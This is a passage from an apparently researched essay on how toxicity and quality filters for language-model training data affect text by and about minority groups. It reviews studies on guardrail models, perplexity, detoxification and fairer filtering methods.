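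Still, strict quality filtering leaves very little AAE. Deas and colleagues compared FineWeb, a large collection of filtered web pages, with FineWeb-Edu, a version limited to educational material. The dialect model labelled about one page in 3,600 as AAE in a sample of FineWeb, but only one in 113,000 in FineWeb-Edu, about 30 times fewer. By the same kind of count, the blocklist used for C4 reduced AAE only from one page in 900 to one in 1,300. Much of what FineWeb-Edu lost was probably song lyrics and lists of artists, but its filter would probably also remove friendly conversation, which isn't educational material.

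Veloso and colleagues found weak evidence that quality filters may have removed more queer slang from training data than toxicity classifiers did. They measured how well a small model trained on Dolma predicted sentences containing each slang term. The model did better on terms whose sentences the quality filter scored highly, while toxicity scores had no significant relationship with its performance. This is only a correlation, and sentences with low quality scores may simply be harder to predict.

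### Four filters and three guardrail models

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) extended the earlier audit to sentences that mention groups. They collected 102,727 web pages from Common Crawl and searched them for names of people, countries and gender identities. They then ran two blocklists, two classifiers and three guardrail models on the sentences. The guardrail models were Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and MD-Judge, which academic researchers developed.

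The table covers sentences that at least one of the four filters was supposed to have flagged already, and gives the share of them that each system flagged.

| System | Cisgender mentions | Transgender mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's list | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| Hatebase's list | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% |
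| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% |

Hatebase's list flagged transgender mentions less often, which Stranisci and colleagues attribute to its lack of words for transgender people. Shutterstock's list and all three guardrail models flagged them more often. The guardrail models agreed with Shutterstock's list more than with any other filter, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.50 for MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. The models may have copied some of the list's errors, but they are also meant to flag sexual content, so some agreement is expected.

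These percentages cover only sentences that at least one filter flagged, so they aren't removal rates for the web. Of the flagged sentences mentioning transgender people, Shutterstock's list flagged 76.8%, but that doesn't show how often such sentences are flagged in the first place. If filters flagged 100 of 10,000 sentences about transgender people and 200 of 10,000 about cisgender people, then at the rates in the table, Shutterstock's list would remove fewer sentences about transgender people (77) than about cisgender people (97). The true removal rate may well be higher for sentences about transgender people, but calculating it would require counting the unflagged sentences for each group too.

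The sample of flagged sentences also seems to include some that no filter flagged. If every sentence had triggered at least one filter, the four filters' rates for each group would add up to at least 100%, but the cisgender rates add up to only 77.3%. The paper reports 72,659 flagged sentences and 257,210 unflagged ones, but gives a combined total of 308,308, which is 21,561 less than their sum. If those 21,561 sentences are in both sets, about 30% of the "flagged" sentences were not flagged, which would explain the low cisgender total. Without them, the cisgender rate for Shutterstock's list would be at least 63%, and the gap between the groups could be much smaller than in the table.

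Mentions of Central America produced the most extreme results. Shutterstock's list flagged 99.3% of these sentences and Llama Guard flagged 95.9%, compared with 26.2% for Llama Guard on the other regions. Stranisci and colleagues set a minimum of 50 sentences per region and don't give the number for Central America, but there must have been more than 400, because Hatebase's list flagged at least one sentence and that made up only 0.2% of the total. The evidence for Eastern Europe is weaker, since its percentages could all have come from as few as 63 sentences.

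Several hundred sentences could still come from a few websites. Rates this close to 100% suggest that the sentences were very similar, perhaps pornographic listings that use nationalities as search terms. The United Nations includes Mexico in Central America, which makes this more plausible. Someone would have to read the sentences and count the websites before concluding that filters remove nearly everything about Central Americans.

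### What the filters missed and what people would keep

Stranisci and colleagues also ran the guardrail models on the 257,210 sentences that had supposedly passed every filter. Each model flagged between 3,921 and 10,800 of them as unsafe, or 1.5% to 4.2%. More than two thirds of Llama Guard's flags were for intellectual property or privacy, which none of the four filters was designed to detect. Qwen3Guard most often flagged non-violent crime and politically sensitive topics.

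MD-Judge's results are more relevant to minority groups. It put 2,948 of the sentences in a category that covers toxicity and harmful portrayals of groups, the kind of content three of the filters were supposed to catch. Some of these sentences were presumably hostile but contained no slurs. But a flag from a guardrail model doesn't prove that a sentence is harmful, and these models were built to check chatbot conversations, not single sentences from web pages.

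To check the systems against human judgement, two linguistics students, a man and a woman, read 500 sentences and decided whether to remove each one. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences flagged by a filter and 91.3% of those flagged by a guardrail model. For example, they would have kept a review that praised two characters, a "blonde baby dyke" and a Black drag queen, which at least some of the systems had flagged. They would also have kept a description of how doctors examine warts, which Dolma's classifier had flagged.

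The 88.5% comes from a sample in which Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included more sentences on which the filters and guardrail models disagreed, so it is not the filters' general error rate. Such a sample is useful for studying difficult cases, but it leaves out many easy ones, such as obvious pornography that every system flags. The students would probably have removed more from a random sample of flagged sentences.

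The students also often disagreed with each other. They gave the same answer for 85% of the sentences, but two people who both keep most sentences will often agree by chance, and kappa, which corrects for this, was only 0.46. If both wanted to remove about the same number, each would have removed about 83 of the 500 sentences, but they would have agreed on removing only about 46. The result therefore depends a good deal on how one counts split votes. Two students also can't represent the many groups mentioned in the text.

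Their reasons show that they were doing more than correcting mistakes. Stranisci and colleagues asked them to weigh the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it, not to say whether it was toxic. They gave practical information as a reason for keeping 76 sentences, political viewpoints for 54 and first-person testimony for 16. They wanted to keep 22 sentences, including an advertisement for "call girls" in Hyderabad, because these made sex workers visible. They wanted to remove 41 others for treating sex workers as merchandise. A developer could reasonably decide to remove the Hyderabad advertisement too, and would then count the filter's flag on it as correct.

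## What filtering does to the trained model

Filtering text out of a corpus matters to users if the model trained on it then writes worse, understands them less well or treats them differently. Researchers have tested this by training models on filtered text, and also by steering models as they write, without changing the training data. Both are forms of detoxification, which means any method of making a language model produce less offensive text, so readers can easily mistake a result about steering for one about filtering.

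### How researchers measure toxic output

The usual test is *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), which Gehman and colleagues built from 100,000 unfinished passages of English web text. A model continues each passage 25 times, and Perspective API scores each continuation from 0 to 1. The "probability of toxicity" is the share of passages with at least one continuation that scores above 0.5.

The probability of toxicity reflects a model's most toxic continuations rather than its typical ones. If every continuation had a 1% chance of scoring above 0.5, the probability that at least one of 25 would do so is 1 − 0.99^25, or 22%.

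Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, used the test on 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on filtered versions of C4. They made these versions by removing every document that Perspective API scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. Even 0.2 is strict, since they consider 0.7 to 0.9 advisable for moderating a website. For comparison, they also filtered the outputs of a model trained on the full C4 dataset. That model wrote up to four continuations, and a separate classifier picked one it rated harmless or, if there was none, the least toxic.

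| Model | Documents kept | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary C4 | 100% | 16% | 44% | 87% |
| Trained on scores up to 0.2 | 85% | 9% | 28% | 63% |
| Trained on scores up to 0.1 | 57% | 11% | 20% | 56% |
| Trained on scores up to 0.05 | 22% | 4% | 17% | 41% |
| Ordinary C4 with output filtering | 100% | 1% | 5% | 31% |

By this measure, filtering the training data clearly works. If all non-toxic prompts were equally risky, the fall from 44% to 17% would mean that the share of single continuations that were toxic fell from 2.3% to about 0.7%. But output filtering did better than the strictest data filter in every column, without removing any documents. Using both reduced the figure for toxic prompts to 8%.

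C4 had already been filtered with Google's blocklist, so these results show only the effect of adding a classifier. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) started from a version of C4 without the blocklist and trained 1.5-billion-parameter models. They compared Shutterstock's word list, several Perspective API thresholds, and an inverse filter that removed the least toxic documents.

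| Filter | Text kept | Change in toxic output | Change in recognising toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.9 removed | 94.9% | −9.0% | −0.9% |
| Scores above 0.7 removed | 85.8% | −23.8% | −1.6% |
| Scores above 0.5 removed | 75.8% | −35.0% | −1.8% |
| Scores above 0.3 removed | 60.8% | −52.1% | −5.2% |
| Shutterstock's list | 78.6% | −25.6% | −1.8% |
| Inverse filter | 92.2% | +15.6% | +1.4% |

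The classifier with a threshold of 0.7 reduced toxic output almost as much as the word list did, but it removed 14% of the text, while the list removed 21%. A developer who wants a less toxic model therefore has little reason to prefer the list, except that it takes less computing power.

Quality filters had the opposite effect, increasing toxic output by 7% to 11% at every threshold Longpre and colleagues tried. This fits the finding that such filters keep a larger share of harmful-flagged sentences than of other sentences from web pages. The explanation may be more complicated, though, because removing the highest-quality documents also increased toxic output, by about 10%.

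### What people thought of the outputs

Both studies used Perspective API to filter the training data and then to evaluate the results. A model that has learned to avoid text that Perspective API rates as toxic will score well, even where the classifier is wrong. Welbl and colleagues therefore asked people to rate 300 continuations from each model, with at least three raters per continuation. The raters also found the detoxified models less toxic, so the improvement was real.

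However, automatic scores became less reliable as toxicity fell. When Perspective API rated continuations from strongly detoxified models as very likely toxic, people considered most of them harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 from the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. Harmless identity mentions make up more of what the classifier flags once most real insults are gone, so this figure doesn't mean that the model wrote about gay people unusually often. A developer who keeps filtering to lower the score may then be removing mostly mentions of gay people.

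The raters had no instructions to make allowances for reclaimed slurs. Welbl and colleagues defend this by arguing that a language model doesn't belong to any group, so it isn't safe for it to use such words even if members of the group can. That seems reasonable for a customer service bot, but less so for a model helping a lesbian novelist with dialogue. Welbl and colleagues accept that their approach would be wrong for some applications.

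### What DialoGPT learned anyway

In *Just Say No*, Baheti, Sap and colleagues (2021) took 2,000 Reddit threads from 2019 and had DialoGPT and GPT-3 each write the next reply. Half the threads ended in a comment that a classifier had rated offensive, and half came from subreddits known for toxic content. Five crowdworkers labelled each thread, and a reply counted as offensive if at least two of them thought so.

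By that standard, 179 of DialoGPT's replies and 389 of GPT-3's were offensive. Baheti and colleagues then searched the offensive replies for 378 profane words and phrases, and found profanity in 66.47% of those by Reddit users, 39.59% of GPT-3's and 3.35% of DialoGPT's (6 of the 179).

The researchers attribute DialoGPT's low rate of profanity to Microsoft's removal of conversations with offensive phrases. This is plausible, but they had no version trained on unfiltered Reddit data for comparison, and GPT-3 differs from DialoGPT in size and training data. The filtered model still insulted people in ordinary words.

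DialoGPT also tended to side with abusive users. In the labelled threads, Reddit users agreed with 41.62% of the offensive comments they replied to and 12.89% of the safe ones. Baheti and colleagues suspect this is because people who dislike an offensive comment often don't reply. Both models had learned this pattern and were almost twice as likely to agree with an offensive comment as with a safe one. In a separate test on 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment, human judges found that DialoGPT agreed in 21.2% of its replies and disagreed in 7.2%, and they rated 26.0% of its replies offensive.

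A model trained on replies that agree with hateful comments learns to agree with such comments, and a blocklist can miss these replies. If someone writes that gay couples shouldn't be allowed to adopt, and another user replies, "Finally someone said it," no blocklist would match the reply. Microsoft checked only the replies in DialoGPT's data, so a hateful comment with listed words could also stay in if the reply contained none.

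A further experiment suggests that removing offensive replies could make a model agree with offensive comments more often. Baheti and colleagues fine-tuned DialoGPT, training it further on a smaller dataset of Reddit replies that a classifier had marked as safe. On 500 offensive threads, its rate of offensive replies fell from 29.6% to 16.0%, but its rate of agreement rose from 13.8% to 18.4%. When they chose replies that were both safe and neutral towards the previous comment, both rates were lower than the original model's, at 18.2% and 9.0%. Classifiers made these judgements, and the one for agreement was often wrong, so the rise in agreement may not be real.

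Peng and colleagues acknowledge similar limits in GODEL, although they discarded three quarters of their Reddit data. They write that social bias and toxicity without openly offensive words remained in the rest, and that the model may give harmful replies, especially to users who try to provoke it.

Filtering can also leave a model unprepared for abuse. *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots* (Jing Xu, Ju and colleagues at Facebook, 2020) tested two ways of filtering Reddit dialogue. One removed a reply if a classifier flagged it or the conversation before it. The other removed every post by any author who had more than 12% of their posts flagged. Xu and colleagues warn that chatbots often copy their input, so a model trained without abusive language may repeat a user's slur. Filtering by author would also multiply the classifier's mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 13% of a Black user's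 comments because of their dialect, the filter would delete the other 87% too.

### Perplexity

To find out whether a model has learned less about a group, researchers usually measure how well it predicts text by or about that group. The standard measure is perplexity. The model reads a text one token at a time and gives each token a probability before seeing it. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N,

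perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model reads "She kissed her wife" and gives the four words probabilities of 1/10, 1/20, 1/2 and 1/25. Their product is 1/10,000, and the perplexity is the fourth root of 10,000, which is 10. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely words. Now suppose a filter had removed most comments by lesbians from the training data, and the model gave "wife" a probability of 1/400 instead of 1/25. That change alone would double the perplexity to 20.

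Some papers report the loss, which is the natural logarithm of perplexity. In this example, it rises from 2.30 to 3.00. When the loss rises by 0.1, perplexity rises by about 10%.

Slang and names are hard for any model to predict, so perplexities for different kinds of text aren't directly comparable. Researchers instead measure how much each perplexity changes after detoxification. An increase means the model has become worse at predicting the text, but it doesn't show that the model would give the person who wrote it a worse answer.

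### Xu and colleagues on detoxified GPT-2

In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) applied four detoxification methods to a medium-sized GPT-2, only one of which changes the data the model itself learns from.

| Method | How it works | Changes the model's training data |
|---|---|---|
| DAPT | Trains the finished model further on non-toxic comments | Yes, in an added last stage |
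| PPLM | Uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it writes | No |
| GeDi | Combines the model's word probabilities with those of a smaller model trained on non-toxic text | No |
| Output filtering | Generates ten continuations and returns the least toxic | No |

The study measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English, on versions of the same tweets in AAE, and on 1,000 other non-toxic tweets with identity mentions such as "gay" or "Muslim". Because the first two sets are paired, a difference in perplexity between the dialects can't come from what the tweets are about.

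Perplexity rose on all three sets, disproportionately on AAE and identity mentions. With PPLM, it rose by a factor of 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and 4.3 on those with identity mentions. Perplexity was about three times as high for AAE as for White-aligned English before detoxification, and nearly 400 times as high with GeDi at its strongest tested setting. The PPLM and GeDi results come from steering, so they are not evidence about filtered training data.

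DAPT comes closer to isolating the effect of filtering, but doesn't manage it either. It also increased perplexity more for AAE and identity mentions, but its training text came from online comments and its test text from Twitter. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch probably explains part of the general increase. Training on any comments, toxic ones included, might make a model worse at tweets, and worse still at AAE tweets if few of the commenters used the dialect. To rule this out, they would have had to fine-tune another copy of GPT-2 on an unfiltered sample of the same comments.

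Crowdworkers also saw the first half of 50 tweets in each dialect, each with one continuation by ordinary GPT-2 and one by a detoxified model. They chose the better continuation for topic, fluency and style. The detoxified models did worse on AAE prompts than on White-aligned ones on every measure, particularly at staying on topic. GeDi's continuations won on topic only half as often after AAE prompts as after White-aligned ones. These ratings are better evidence of harm to users than perplexity is, but most of them again concern steering. Overall, crowdworkers rated every detoxified model except the DAPT one less fluent than ordinary GPT-2.

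### Welbl and colleagues on filtered C4

Welbl and colleagues provide better evidence on filtering because they trained whole models on filtered data. Filtering raised the loss on ordinary C4 text from 2.37 to 2.42 at a threshold of 0.2, and to 2.66 at the strictest threshold, 0.05. The model trained at the strictest threshold predicted text about as well as a model a third of its size trained on unfiltered data.

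Filtering mainly worsened the model's predictions on text that Perspective API scores as toxic. At a threshold of 0.2, the loss on documents scoring below 0.1 rose by only 0.03, or about 3% in perplexity. On documents scoring 0.5 or more, it rose by 0.54, or about 72%. A developer might welcome a higher loss on abuse, but these documents also include the classifier's false positives.

Welbl and colleagues used sentences from Wikipedia to test how well the models predicted text about different groups. The ordinary model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. After filtering, the loss rose more for sentences about female actors. It also rose more for sentences about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans than for those about European Americans. Filtering had the largest effect on sentences about Hispanic Americans, even though these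 had been the easiest to predict, so the increase in loss wasn't limited to text the model already predicted poorly.

The text by each group came from tweets that Blodgett's dialect model had rated at least 80% likely to be in African American English (AAE) or White-aligned English. The ordinary model had a loss of 5.53 on the AAE tweets and 4.77 on the White-aligned ones, so its perplexity was already about twice as high for AAE. Filtering raised the loss for both, but more for AAE. Deas and colleagues found that AAE was scarce on web pages even without the blocklist, which probably explains most of the original gap.

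These results show that filtering training data with a classifier can make a model worse at predicting text by and about minority groups, but they don't establish why. The filtered models learned from fewer documents, and Welbl and colleagues did not train a model on an equally small random sample for comparison. Any cut, even a random one, might worsen predictions most for rare kinds of text, although this wouldn't explain the result for Hispanic Americans very well.

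Human raters scored the detoxified models within 4% of the ordinary model on grammar, and within 1% on comprehensibility and consistency with the prompt. These ratings used general web prompts, so they don't show how well the models continue text written in African American English.

AAE speakers may also benefit from filtering. Welbl and colleagues had people rate the toxicity of models' continuations of AAE and White-aligned tweets. The average rating after AAE tweets fell from 0.11 for the ordinary model to 0.02 for the model trained on the most strictly filtered data. After White-aligned tweets, it fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The margins of error are wide because each combination of model and dialect had 100 samples. Perspective API still scored the filtered model's continuations as more toxic after AAE tweets than after White-aligned ones, but the human raters did not, so the remaining gap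 may be due to bias in the classifier.

Welbl and colleagues also warn that a small change in loss can hide a large bias, and they prove it for output filtering. Suppose a filter accepts every possible text with a probability of at least ε. It can then reduce the probability of any text by a factor of at most 1/ε. Spread over n tokens, the loss per token rises by no more than

−(1/n) × ln ε

If a filter let through only 1% of the 100-token texts about female actors, the model would almost never write about female actors. Yet its loss on those texts, the standard measure, would rise by at most 0.046, which is a small change.

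### Recognising and correcting toxic text

A model trained on little abusive text may be worse at recognising abuse, which matters if a website uses the model for moderation. Longpre and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models to detect offensive text and tested them on collections of hateful and biased statements. Most filters lowered scores by less than 2%, but removing all text with a toxicity score above 0.3 lowered them by 5.2%. The drop was largest on examples that people had written to fool classifiers. On the most difficult set of these, the score fell from 84.2 to 75.6.

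Toxicity filtering also reduced scores on general question answering, by an average of 2.0% at a threshold of 0.5. Longpre and colleagues suggest this could be because the models had less text to learn from. That is probably not the whole explanation, since a quality filter that removed a similar amount of text raised the scores.

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that some toxic data makes a model easier to correct later. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, a small open model, on a fixed amount of C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content. They then tried several ways of making each model less toxic and tested the results on ToxiGen, whose hateful statements target 13 groups, including ethnic and sexual minorities and disabled people. The table gives average toxicity on a scale from 0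 to 100.

| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| A prompt asking for respectful output | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| Training on preferences between answers | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering of internal activity | 36.30 | 16.25 |

Training on 4chan text made the uncorrected model more toxic, but after every correction it was less toxic than the model trained without 4chan. The benefit was small with fine-tuning and large with preference training and steering. With steering, adding more than 10% 4chan text made the results worse again.

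Li and colleagues attribute this to how models store concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has separate directions in its internal activity, so concepts overlap. If it has seen little toxic text, its representation of toxicity may overlap more with unrelated concepts, and steering the model away from toxicity can then disturb those too. In a toy model, a rare pattern overlapped less with others as they added examples of it. Simple classifiers also detected toxicity in Olmo-1B's internal activity slightly better when the model's training data included 4chan text.

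Li and colleagues experimented on the training data itself, holding the amount of clean text constant. But they added abuse rather than coming-out stories or African American English, so their results support keeping some hostile text and don't show what a model gains from the harmless text that filters delete by mistake. Releasing a model trained this way without correcting it would also be risky.

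### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Experiments on other models show that toxic training data can make a model less safe. *DATE-LM* (2025) reports on three models trained with and without a small share of unsafe examples. Llama 3.1-8B gave unsafe responses to 40.7% of prompts on a test of toxic chat when trained with these examples, compared with 32.0% without them. All three models behaved less safely on every test when trained with the unsafe examples.

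In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) measured stereotype bias in small models similar to BERT, trained on a corpus of 100 million words, by testing how often a model preferred a stereotyped sentence to one that contradicted the stereotype. Removing toxic sentences from the corpus reduced this bias more than removing the same number of non-toxic sentences. The comparison matters because they also found that more capable models tend to show more bias, so a filter could lower the bias score just by making a model worse.

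*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) fairly describes the evidence as mixed, since harmful pretraining data sometimes improves a system's safety and sometimes reduces it. The effect probably depends on what happens after pretraining. Li and colleagues also found that toxic data made a model worse when it wasn't corrected afterwards, so their work doesn't necessarily conflict with the studies that favour filtering.

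None of these newer experiments measured how well a model handles AAE or writing by queer people after filtering. The best evidence on this is still from 2021 and comes from models with 1.4 billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards. Developers still filter training data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing "not safe for work" content for a new model, but its account of the filtering doesn't report any effects on particular groups.

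### The case for filtering

People who oppose filtering because they think it harms minority groups also have to consider what an unfiltered model would do to those groups. Baheti and colleagues found that women and LGBTQ people were among the most common targets of Reddit users' offensive replies. In Kurrek and colleagues' sample, contemptuous uses of slurs far outnumbered reclaimed ones. A developer who keeps everything to save the reclaimed uses therefore also keeps a great deal of abuse aimed at the same people.

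Models learn offensive language from their training data. On prompts about gender, race and religion, 3.9% of the continuations by Longpre and colleagues' unfiltered model were highly toxic. Filtering with the word list reduced this to 2.3%, and filtering at the strictest classifier threshold reduced it to 1.2%. Perspective API scored the continuations, so some of the reduction may be in harmless mentions of identity, but probably not all of it.

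The two kinds of harm also differ in how much they hurt users and how easily users notice them. A gay teenager who asks a chatbot for advice will notice if it agrees with the classmates who insulted him, but may not notice that it predicts his phrasing slightly less accurately. If filtering has left the chatbot unable to give him useful advice, he may not realise that a better answer was possible, and nobody will record a complaint.

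Toxicity filtering doesn't seem to give lasting protection against abusive output. Its defenders can argue that later safeguards are easier to remove. Jing Xu's team points out that anyone who downloads an open model can leave out a separate safety classifier, and a model that never learned to be abusive wouldn't need one. However, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that filtering made models resistant to being retaught dangerous biological knowledge, but contrasts this with studies in which filtering did not durably prevent toxic output. One likely reason is that explaining how to make a pathogen takes specialist knowledge, while an insult can consist entirely of ordinary words.

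The case for removing abuse is therefore strong, but it doesn't justify removing everything a filter flags. The 2021 experiments can't separate the effects of removing abuse from the effects of removing false positives, because every filtered model was trained on data with both removed.

### From lost text to worse service

The claim that filtering harms minority users has three steps. A filter deletes harmless text by or about a group, the model learns less from what remains, and members of the group get worse answers. Audits of filters support the first step, at least for web pages, and Welbl and colleagues' results support the second, at least for strict classifiers. The third step is still an inference. *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms* (2025), for example, cites the bias of filters as a reason chatbots may have trouble with minority dialects,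 but poor performance on African American English could equally come from how little of it the data contained before filtering.

The evidence is weaker still for Reddit. Welbl et al. and Longpre et al. filtered mostly web pages, which are longer than most Reddit comments. None of these experiments compared models trained on filtered and unfiltered Reddit comments on text by or about minority groups.

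Such an experiment could also test whether the false positives matter. Researchers would train one model on filtered comments, a second on the same comments plus the harmless ones the filter had wrongly removed, and a third on the filtered comments plus an equal amount of other harmless text. If the second model gave better answers to members of the affected groups than the other two, without becoming more abusive, that would show that the false positives had made the filtered model's answers worse. Trhlik and colleagues can train a model in about 30 hours on one graphics processor, so a small version need not be expensive. Their corpus would be a poor starting point, though, because LGBTQ terms make up only 0.017% of it, or about 17,000 words.

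## Making filters more accurate and accountable

Developers can try to build filters that remove abuse but keep coming-out stories. Some proposals give the filter information beyond a comment's words, such as its subreddit or dialect. Others make the filter delete less text per match, or let outsiders check what it deleted.

### Using the subreddit and the thread

Dolma's classifiers scored each sentence by itself, although the corpus records which subreddit each one came from. A classifier that also received the subreddit's name could learn that a slur in r/askgaybros is more likely to be reclaimed than the same slur in r/politics. Adding the rest of the thread would help it recognise quotation and banter, but it would have to process much more text for each comment.

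Most tests of this idea concern moderation. For *PluRule*, Kachwala, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected 13,371 comments that moderators in 1,989 subreddits had publicly replied to, saying that the comment broke a rule. The researchers paired each comment with another from the same discussion that no moderator had objected to. Language models received the subreddit's description and rules, and had to choose which rule, if any, a comment broke. Always answering "No rules broken" would be right half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was right 55.0% of the time with no further context, and at most 57.7% when it also saw the earlier comments, the original post and labels showing who was speaking.

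This is less discouraging for training data than it looks. Accuracy was 69% on rules about civility but only 44% on rules about relevance, and a developer has little reason to delete a comment for being off topic. Kachwala and colleagues also left out comments that moderators had deleted, which probably included the most obvious abuse. Much stronger models have come out since GPT-5.2. But the study also excluded adult subreddits, where a filter needs context to tell sexual advice from obscenity.

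Showing a model past moderation decisions may help more than giving it written rules. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) tested two models, Jev and Laya, first with the rules alone and then with the rules plus five earlier decisions about similar comments in the same subreddit. In six large subreddits, adding the decisions raised Jev's accuracy from 52.7% to 65.1%, but Laya's fell from 38.1% to 36.7%. On the benchmark's much broader test set, Jev gained only about 5 points. Moderators presumably rule on few reclaimed slurs in some of the six subreddits, such as r/excel and r/pokemontrades.

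Mazzoni and Failla warn that earlier moderation decisions can also pass on old bias. If the moderators of a large subreddit have always removed transgender women's posts about work as "political", a model that follows their example will remove the next one too. Decisions from one subreddit may be a poor guide to another. In *Decoding the Rule Book*, Kim, Beniwal and colleagues (2025) found that subreddits enforce seemingly shared norms differently, including which language they tolerate. *Asking for It* describes models trained on moderation records from Reddit and Lemmy, a similar site, that outperformed earlier systems when given all of a community's rules.

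### A community's ordinary language

A filter could also learn how members of a community normally talk. *Suum Cuique* (Khalid, Rusert and Srinivasan, 2022) starts from the idea that communities discourage language they find taboo, so expressions common in a community are unlikely to be taboo there. The paper uses "taboo" to cover hateful, offensive and abusive language.

Khalid and colleagues collected Reddit comments, mostly from 2018, from 19 subreddits for Native Americans, Hispanic people, Hawaiians, South Asians and African Americans. For each group, they trained a version of BERT to distinguish its comments from those of the other four. The model's score measures its confidence that a comment came from that community. They treated scores of at least 0.85 as typical, and 52% to 64% of a community's own comments reached that level, depending on the community.

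They suggest using these scores to double-check a toxicity classifier. If the classifier flags a comment that is typical of the community, a member of the community or a more specialised program would review it. They haven't tested this procedure, but they ran a small user study on the idea behind it. Two African American and two South Asian Reddit users judged comments that were typical of their own community and that toxicity classifiers had confidently flagged.

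Of the 78 comments that classifiers had flagged as offensive and two South Asian judges reviewed, both judges found 60 harmless and only 3 offensive. In one harmless comment, somebody explained why they "don't fuck with Biryani", a rice dish. Two African American judges reviewed 80 flagged comments, and both found 27 harmless and 31 offensive. A filter that automatically restored every typical comment, without a second look, would have restored more comments that both African American judges found offensive than comments that both found harmless.

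The study also had no comparison group, because Khalid and colleagues didn't ask the judges about flagged comments that weren't typical of the community. The judges might have rejected just as many of those flags, in which case the community score would add nothing.

Another difficulty is that the score measures what is distinctive about a community, including its favourite topics, not just what is common there. When Khalid and colleagues applied their models to posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, that annotators had labelled hateful, the South Asian model rated 25.4% of them as typical. They interpret this as a sign that the labels are biased against South Asians. However, some of these posts may have scored high because they were about South Asians or their religions, in which case the method would misclassify attacks on a group as the group's own speech.

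The method would also miss hateful language in communities where it is common. Racist remarks were typical in r/CoonTown, so a model trained on that subreddit would treat them as normal. Khalid and colleagues' own example is less extreme but raises the same problem. They point out that most of Reddit considers "autistic" derogatory, while members of r/wallstreetbets, a forum about trading shares, use it to describe themselves. This may show that the word doesn't offend the traders, but autistic people could still object to how the traders use it.

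A developer could reduce this risk by applying the method only in communities whose members belong to the group that a word targets. The filter would then treat common use of "dyke" in a subreddit for lesbians as a reason to keep a comment, but not common use of a slur for transgender people in a subreddit for gay men. Somebody would have to read enough of each community's comments to decide whether it qualifies.

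### Labels from the people concerned

A classifier trained on unfair labels will be unfair too. Khalid and colleagues had the same four people check 73 tweets, all typical of the judges' communities and all labelled taboo by earlier annotators. The two African American judges rejected the same 30 of 50 labels, and the two South Asian judges rejected the same 19 of 23. These tweets were chosen because their labels were likely to be wrong, so the error rate for the full datasets is probably lower.

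Having members of the affected groups label all the training examples would correct some of these errors, but it means recruiting them, paying them and asking them to read a lot of abuse about themselves. It is cheaper to tell the existing annotators which dialect a comment is in. Sap and colleagues' annotators were less likely to call tweets offensive when they were told the dialect. However, the dialect must first be identified, and Blodgett's model for doing this was often wrong about web pages.

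Developers can also add harmless examples to a classifier's training data. Khalid and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Dixon and colleagues, whose toxicity classifier had learned to penalise words such as "gay" and "Muslim". Adding harmless comments that contained those words counteracted the bias. Because the added comments can be obviously harmless, nobody has to settle difficult cases, but such comments may not teach a classifier much about reclaimed slurs.

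Members of a group also disagree about such cases, and Chance and colleagues argue that these disagreements carry information. *ETHICS WHITEPAPER* (Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues, 2024), a guide to research on language models, describes two ways to keep that information. A developer can record how the answers were divided, so that if four of ten lesbian annotators object to a comment, its label is 0.4 instead of "harmless". The developer can also model each group's answers separately, but this assumes that people who share a trait answer alike, and it has worked better on some datasets than on others. Either way, the developer has to decide how much objection is enough to delete a comment.

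### Separate thresholds

If a classifier gives one group's comments higher scores, a developer could compensate by setting a higher threshold for that group. This doesn't require retraining the classifier, but it can let through more abuse.

Suppose a developer uses a filter to score 1,000 comments in African American English (AAE) and 1,000 in White-aligned English. In each set, 900 comments are harmless and 100 are abusive. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter deletes 180 harmless AAE comments (20%) but only 45 harmless White-aligned ones (5%). It also deletes 80 abusive comments from each set. In total, it deletes 260 AAE comments and 125 White-aligned ones, a ratio of about two to one. This ratio is realistic, since Khalid and colleagues report that the classifiers in Davidson and colleagues' study flagged tweets by probable Black authors 1.8 to 2.6 times as often as others.

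The developer can equalise the false positive rates by raising the threshold for AAE or by lowering it for White-aligned English:

| Thresholds | Harmless AAE deleted | Abusive AAE missed | Harmless White-aligned deleted | Abusive White-aligned missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for both | 180 | 20 | 45 | 20 |
| 0.8 for AAE, 0.5 for White-aligned | 45 | 50 | 45 | 20 |
| 0.5 for AAE, 0.3 for White-aligned | 180 | 20 | 180 | 10 |

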